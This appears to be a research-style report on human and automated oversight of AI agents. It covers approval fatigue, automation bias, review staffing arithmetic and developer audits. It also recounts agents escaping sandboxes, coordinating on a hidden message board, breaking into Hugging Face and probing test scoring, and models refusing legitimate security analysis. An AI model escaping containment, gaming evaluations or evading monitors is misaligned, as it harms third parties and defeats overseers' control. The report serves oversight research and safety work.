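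People who see one case at a time cannot detect some failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model that warned of sepsis in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognised this because each alert concerned a single patient. Gaube and colleagues therefore add "systemic" oversight, in which staff look for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed.

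### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in clinics.

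A missing warning can mislead people too. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers were tested on cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. They found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but 39% with the system's prompts. Staff who watch agents through an alarm system could become less alert in the same way when no alarm sounds.

Training may not solve the problem. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given a language model's advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given the advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

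People who supervise coding agents make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

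A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic had warned about users carelessly approving constant requests, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe.

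Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated reviewer, which makes its product more convenient. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests people may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

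Approval also fails when people turn it off or can't understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

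### Loss of skill

Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents have the same effect. It recommends rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep up their skills.

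The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and the three months after (648). Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study wasn't randomised and differences in patients or season could explain part of the fall.

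A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of detection skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

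Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which could explain why the results differ. The decline may therefore be a temporary effect of relying on AI. This would be only partly reassuring for the supervision of agents, because supervisors work with AI every day and must step in at short notice, much like the Polish doctors. AI may also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

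### When people and AI do better together

The largest success in Sánchez's review is a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings per image, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, which suggests that the reduced reading didn't lead to more missed cases.

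The result was different when 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, so adding a person doesn't always improve on a system's own work. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this is right, people will supervise agents best where checking an action is much easier than choosing it.

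Better information can make approval more effective. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers judged agents' requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. Volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw what the action would lead to and the evidence for it accepted 24.2%. They took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and accepted slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%. Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence in any form, and the study was too small to show whether a summary of the consequences worked better than a plain log.

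Feedback may also help. After the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three programs had performed, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the gain.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the company needs 500 reviewers on duty to check all 60,000. If a filter sends reviewers only the riskiest 1%, or 600 actions an hour, the company needs five on duty. To cover those five positions day and night, it would need to employ about 21 people working 40 hours a week.

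The result depends heavily on how long a proper check takes.

| Time per action | Reviewers on duty to check everything | To check the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 134 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 5 |
| 10.8 minutes | 10,800 | 108 |

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants took roughly eight seconds to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. They stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's instructions. The last row uses programmers' average time on tasks that involved fixing a hidden fault. Thirty seconds is therefore reasonable for a simple request with good evidence, but far too short for complicated code.

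If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then 144 of the fleet's 1.44 million daily actions are harmful. If the filter catches 95% of those and sends them to the reviewers, about 7 a day still pass unseen.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approved 24.2% of the harmful actions they saw, another 33 would go ahead, for a total of about 40 a day. If they stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the total would be about 125. Only about one in 105 of the actions they reviewed would be harmful, so a reviewer would see a harmful one roughly every 50 minutes. For the volunteers who approved 24.2%, half the requests were harmful, and people may well be less alert when harm is rare.

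### Approval for irreversible actions

The simplest way to reduce the burden is to ask people only about actions that nobody can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a process that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that go to a recycle bin.

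This approach need not stop all work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that an agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the action awaiting approval. But the approach depends on sorting actions accurately. When Yan had a language model classify tools by their consequences and simulated a ban on each type of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

Judging each action separately can also miss harm that builds up across a fleet of agents. A hospital can cancel one mistaken order for gloves, but if 1,000 purchasing agents place such orders within a minute, they could empty a supplier's warehouse before anyone cancels them. A limit on the fleet's total orders would address this better than requiring more approvals.

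### Autonomy earned through a record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain, and points to graduated autonomy, in which operators match checks to the length and stakes of a task. For example, an agent might start under close supervision and gain freedom as it builds a record of reliable work, as a new employee does.

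It takes a long record to justify giving an agent much freedom. By the rule for clean tests, 30,000 actions without a harmful one would give 95% confidence that the rate of harm is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. One agent taking 60 actions an hour would need 500 hours to complete them. A fleet of 1,000 identical agents could do so in half an hour, but a supplier's price change or a network failure might not happen in that time. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 produced 144 harmful actions a day in the example above.

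An agent's record is also only as reliable as the supervision behind it. Testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands would have given a dangerous agent a nearly clean record. A deployer should therefore base that record on actual outcomes and carefully checked samples, not approvals, and return to closer supervision after a major update.

### AI-assisted review

AI can review actions much faster than people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second agent checks any action that would take a coding agent outside its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewing agent checked the other 720. It denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three,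 so people received three requests instead of 720.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Both companies were testing their own products, but the gap between 89% and the 13.6% for people is large enough that automated review probably beats a tired person clicking through requests. Neither company claims automated review is sufficient. Trębacz and colleagues say it offers no guarantees and isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

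The main objection, already raised about AI monitors in banking, is that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the agents it checks. Anthropic's figures show a similar overlap between its automated reviewer and human testers. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Having a tired person check what the automated reviewer let through would therefore have helped very little.

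Shared blind spots can also concentrate harm. A filter that catches 95% of harmful actions might catch nearly all of most kinds but none of one kind. If an update made every agent repeat that kind of action, the filter would let all of those actions through on the same day. Fixed limits on spending or deletion reduce this risk because they don't depend on any model's judgement.

People would struggle to find such a gap by checking actions at random. In the example, the 7 missed actions are among about 1.43 million that the filter doesn't flag each day, so someone who checked 1,000 of those a day would find one about every 200 days. Regularly testing the filter with many kinds of simulated harmful actions would be quicker.

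Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. People may be more useful monitoring all the agents together. They could notice, for example, that cancelled orders had doubled within an hour, and pause every agent involved. But a deployer can do this only for its own agents. If the same fault affects agents at hundreds of firms, each firm may see only a small rise in errors, and none has the authority to pause the others' agents.

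## Records of agents in use and of failures that spread

The developer of a widely used model, unlike a single deployer, has records from thousands of customers, which partly show how much freedom people allow agents. Evidence about failures that spread between organisations comes from official investigations and the companies involved. The older cases concern ordinary software.

### How much freedom people give agents

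Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on a sample of Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. But its longest stretches of work grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

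People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This interpretation is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, so many interruptions probably had little to do with safety.

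In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

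The 0.8% figure suggests that requiring human approval for irreversible actions may be practical. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example take 60,000 actions an hour. At that rate, 480 would be irreversible, and four reviewers could check them at 30 seconds each. But the system would still have to identify irreversible actions accurately, and these range from emailing customers to far more serious actions.

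Anthropic's data leave out agents built on other companies' models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Agents that make many small calls also count for more in the data than agents that make a few important ones. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell real work from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. Agents that a firm runs on its own computers with downloaded models may leave no record with any developer.

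A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Both samples include only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents that another program starts with nobody present. They also predate Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably higher now.

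For agents from other companies, researchers depend largely on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published results from outside testers. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Outside China, most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The index covers well-known products, so it leaves out agents that firms build for their own use. Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results.

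### Three failures of ordinary software

The flash crash of 2010, Knight Capital's losses in 2012 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 involved programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents. These cases are still useful because investigators established in detail how each failure spread and what stopped it.

| Failure | Size | Time to stop | Main missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier | About 13 minutes for index futures, nearly half an hour for shares | A price limit on a large sell order, and automatic pauses for individual shares |
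| Knight Capital | Over 4 million unintended trades | About 45 minutes | A limit that cut off trading automatically |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the devices | Release to a small group first |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the flash crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of index futures for one investor. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by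 only about 200.

An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. By then, the fall had spread to shares, where few buyers remained because many firms' systems had stopped trading. The harm spread across organisations, though exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The trigger remains disputed. The futures exchange questioned how much the large order mattered, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash.

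Knight's failure began when a technician didn't copy a new program to one of its eight servers, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. The new program reused an old signal, and on that server the signal activated a program Knight had stopped using years before. The old program didn't detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the other seven servers, which activated the old one there too.

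The SEC put Knight's loss at over $460 million, slightly more than the firm's first estimate of $440 million. Despite its size, this was mainly a local failure. Most of the loss stayed within the firm, although Knight's orders also moved the prices of dozens of shares. Srivastava and Sah note that Knight almost ran out of capital and another company acquired it.

CrowdStrike's failure was systemic because one update to its security software crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks that had no dealings with one another, much as the common-exposure theorem describes. According to the company's root cause analysis, the update needed 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. A bug in an automatic checker had let the update pass, and CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once. If CrowdStrike had sent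 the update to 1% of the devices first and watched the results, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The lessons about speed, feedback and shared components don't depend on how a program makes its decisions, so they apply to agents too. But agents differ from fixed programs in other ways. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can restore an earlier version for every customer without anyone visiting each machine, although this wouldn't undo what the agents had already done. Agents are also less predictable, and some can search for a way around a restriction.

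### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is common in capability tests.

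The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. They used this service to post messages to each other and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
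| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to the test but advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, OpenAI closes the known routes, unknowingly wipes the message board and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents create a new board and reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 to 20 | OpenAI investigates a separate alert and connects its agents to the break-in |

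The agents got in using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Within 13 hours of running their first command there, they had gone from one processing unit to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 units and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents did less damage than this access might suggest. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of the actions failed, and an employee who worked on the reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

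Hugging Face had noticed the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran an open model on its own computers instead. At that stage, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved.

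#### How the behaviour spread

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. These were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the agents on the board, or nearly 60%, went on to attack Hugging Face.

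Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. Another objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission and continued. This is contagion by persuasion, one of the two routes in the earlier formula. The incident doesn't provide a value for the rate of spread, because agents also found the board on their own and OpenAI kept launching new agents.

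Common exposure also contributed. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Hundreds of agents on similar models therefore had the same reason to look for a way around the test.

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company inferred that they meant to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In their account, the agents could already generate the codes that counted as answers, but wrongly thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says its version had no such check, so the extra effort couldn't have raised their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them,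 might have helped more.

Evidence from outside this incident gives some support to the idea of contagion. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents on four models a half-finished task in which an earlier agent had already begun to break the rules. The agents then broke the rules in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. An agent that seldom starts harmful behaviour may therefore often continue it. The researchers used a modified model to write the harmful beginnings, so they didn't observe an outbreak that started and spread by itself.

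Wu and colleagues describe another episode in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including test answers and ways around restrictions. They caution that these incidents don't show how such behaviour spreads. Agents may find the same meeting place through a hidden connection, or because they received similar tasks and searched in similar ways.

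#### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In another test, giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI ran both checks after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the same safeguards would handle an unfamiliar attack.

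People had also missed chances to stop the agents. The team that saw the message board in May didn't get the warning to the leaders who handled the July outage. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have been fast enough for an attack that took hours to develop, but not for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

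#### Did the harm spread?

The harm reached other organisations besides Hugging Face, but it didn't become systemic. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and used an account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. But they didn't compromise Modal's platform, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed the public models or datasets that others download.

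On July 13, an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed adding the change to the main version. Someone closed the proposal, and the change never reached a released product. A harmful change to software or models that thousands of firms download from Hugging Face could have spread much further.

The evidence for this incident is unusually good because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts. But the outside investigators weren't fully independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, worked from records OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though the investigators say any important removals are marked. They also admit they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than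 OpenAI's products have, so the incident shows what capable agents can do without those safeguards, but it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use attack other companies.

### The warnings about OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, files and messaging accounts, became very popular within weeks in early 2026, before most users or employers had worked out how to isolate it.

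Much of the danger came from add-ons called skills, which users download from a shared marketplace. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. It linked 335 of these to a single campaign, which used them to install programs that steal passwords and other data. Other researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take control of a user's agent after the user opened a malicious link. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw, but each user had to install the new version.

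Two firms could run OpenClaw on models from different companies and still install the same malicious skill from the marketplace, so choosing a different model wouldn't remove this shared exposure. How malicious skills can reach multiple organisations is well documented, but there is less evidence of the harm they have caused. Koi Security counted the malicious skills but not the people who lost data through them, and a user who installed one may never have noticed.

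The most popular gathering place for these agents was Moltbook, a social network where they post messages. In February, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. It contained about 1.5 million access keys that an outsider could have used to post as the agents. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's warning. A similar lapse at a service where agents exchange instructions about real work could let one attacker influence agents at many firms.

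### The outages of November 2026

Failures that occur close together can look systemic when they aren't. In mid-November 2026, technical problems hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

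Coincidence is a reasonable explanation. Suppose large organisations have an average of one widely noticed outage a week, all unrelated. The chance of five or more in a given week would be about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. Once people are alert to a pattern, they also notice outages they would otherwise have ignored. When Grantham-Philips and colleagues updated their story, they added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, but this doesn't show that the other events had a common cause.

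AI may still have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations are hurrying to fix those flaws before attackers can use them. A hurried fix can itself cause an outage, which is how the US director of national intelligence explained the one at the National Security Agency. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning. If an AI tool found a serious flaw in a program that thousands of firms use, they might all install the same untested fix within days, and a mistake in it would affect them all at once, as the mistake in CrowdStrike's update did.

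### Why incident counts say little about risk

Known incidents are a selective sample. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in, but for weeks before that OpenAI's agents had been misusing the company's own systems without the public knowing. Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access only by searching old transcripts. A small firm that can't tell an agent's mistake from an employee's may never report one. New legal duties to report incidents will raise the number of reports even if agents become no more dangerous.

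It is also unclear what to count. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or 17,600 actions. A database that records it as one incident gives it the same weight as one agent deleting one user's files.

Even a complete list of incidents would need to be compared with total use. If reported incidents doubled in a year while agents' actions quadrupled, the rate per action would halve. No public source counts all agents' actions, and the number of agents is a poor substitute. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. Many of those agents may have done almost nothing.

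The greatest difficulty is that the disasters of most concern may not have happened yet. By the rule for clean tests, two years of wide use without a fleet-wide disaster still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, an average rate of just under 1.5 a year, which would be alarming. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but agents are gaining users and permissions, so the early years would be even weaker evidence about later ones.

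Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more to learn from. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes that could have led to an accident. A similar system for agents could include alerts that turned out to matter, such as the one OpenAI's staff traced to ExploitGym two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

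## Audits of how developers manage risk and answer for it

OpenAI wasn't running its AI monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. No test of a model would have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company worked. To check whether a developer manages risk as it promised in its documents, auditors have to examine the people, tools and rules around the model. Most of that evidence is inside the company, so outsiders depend on what it publishes, what it lets them see and what its employees tell them.

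### Controllers, actions and feedback

Systems-safety analysis, which engineers use in aviation and other hazardous industries, treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, even if no part broke. An analyst describes the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, team or program) acts on a process and receives feedback on the result. The analyst looks for weaknesses in these loops, such as an action that is nobody's job or feedback that arrives too late.

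In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a developer whose staff use an AI agent to write the company's own software. They defined loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected methods that multiply probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so there are no frequencies to use.

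They combined companies' safety frameworks and risk reports with the relevant laws into one description of a typical developer, checked each loop in it and found about 50 gaps. The documents describe technical barriers such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review fairly fully. They are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four control actions have no named executor:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
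- assessing catastrophic risk and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent's work
- reporting incidents.

The second item matches a legal duty in California, so outsiders should be able to check who carries it out.

Similarly, the documents describe the sandbox and the list of commands an agent may run, but not who writes and updates these permission rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could all miss a gradual loosening of the rules. The documents also let a named controller widen an agent's deployment by allowing temporary use before an audit, but they name nobody who can narrow it.

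These gaps are in the public record of a generic company, and a practice missing from that record may still exist. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress say that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October 2026. Somebody at OpenAI can evidently narrow a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts might draw the loops differently, so a count of 50 gaps isn't a score of how well a company manages risk.

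### Controls that act too late or wear down

In one of the paper's scenarios, the oversight team correctly shuts down an agent, but only after it has done harm, either because the alert waited in a queue or because the company's approval procedure was slow. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to appear, an analyst needs 20 to read it and a manager takes another 40 to approve the shutdown. If the agent's code goes live after an hour, the shutdown order comes half an hour too late even though everyone followed the rules, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't help.

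The paper's public sources describe monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI that examines a session only after it ends, so a person may approve code before the monitor has scored it. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which checks actions before they leave the sandbox, would partly solve this problem.

Controls can also weaken even when everyone does their job. Staff under pressure to work faster may grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never detect anything and review more code each day. Suppose a harmful change has to get past four independent checks, each of which misses 10% of such changes. One in 10,000 would get through. If each check's miss rate doubles to 20%, 16 in 10,000 would get through, a 16-fold increase.

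Carlucci and colleagues describe three other ways this can happen. Switching to a new model can suddenly make monitors calibrated on the old one out of date. An agent's code and tests can gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work. And reviewers usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may check whether the two match rather than whether the code is safe.

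The paper derives these patterns from documents rather than from observing staff, so auditors can use it as a list of things to check but not as evidence of how common they are. To check for them, an auditor would need figures over time, such as how long staff take to act on alerts and how many old permission exceptions remain. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give an auditor the full data in confidence, because full publication could help attackers.

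### Ratings of the companies' frameworks

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Seven reviewers graded each company from A to F in each domain, based on evidence gathered up to June 3, including companies' answers to a survey. The institute then averaged their grades.

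Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66, where an A is worth 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. On safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute gave a top grade of B− and two Fs.

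The reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap. The reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group.

The grades are less exact than they look. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic fell just short of a B−, which is worth 2.7. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher throughout, its average would have been about 2.70.

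Opinions about policy also affect the grades. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors, and called this a "moving goalpost". Someone who accepts the companies' argument that holding back alone achieves little might grade them more generously, though a pledge that depends on a rival's behaviour still gives the public less assurance.

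A larger limitation is that the index mostly rates what companies disclose. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain because of its broad range of evaluations and work with outside testers. The month the index appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The reviewers' evidence stopped before the break-in, but by then a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the forbidden message board.

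### Departures from established risk management

Ziosi and colleagues compare developers' practice with established risk management standards and sort the problems they find by cause: scientists don't yet agree on a method, developers' methods conflict with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but companies do it badly or not at all. The cause matters because more research won't help if a company already has a method and ignores it.

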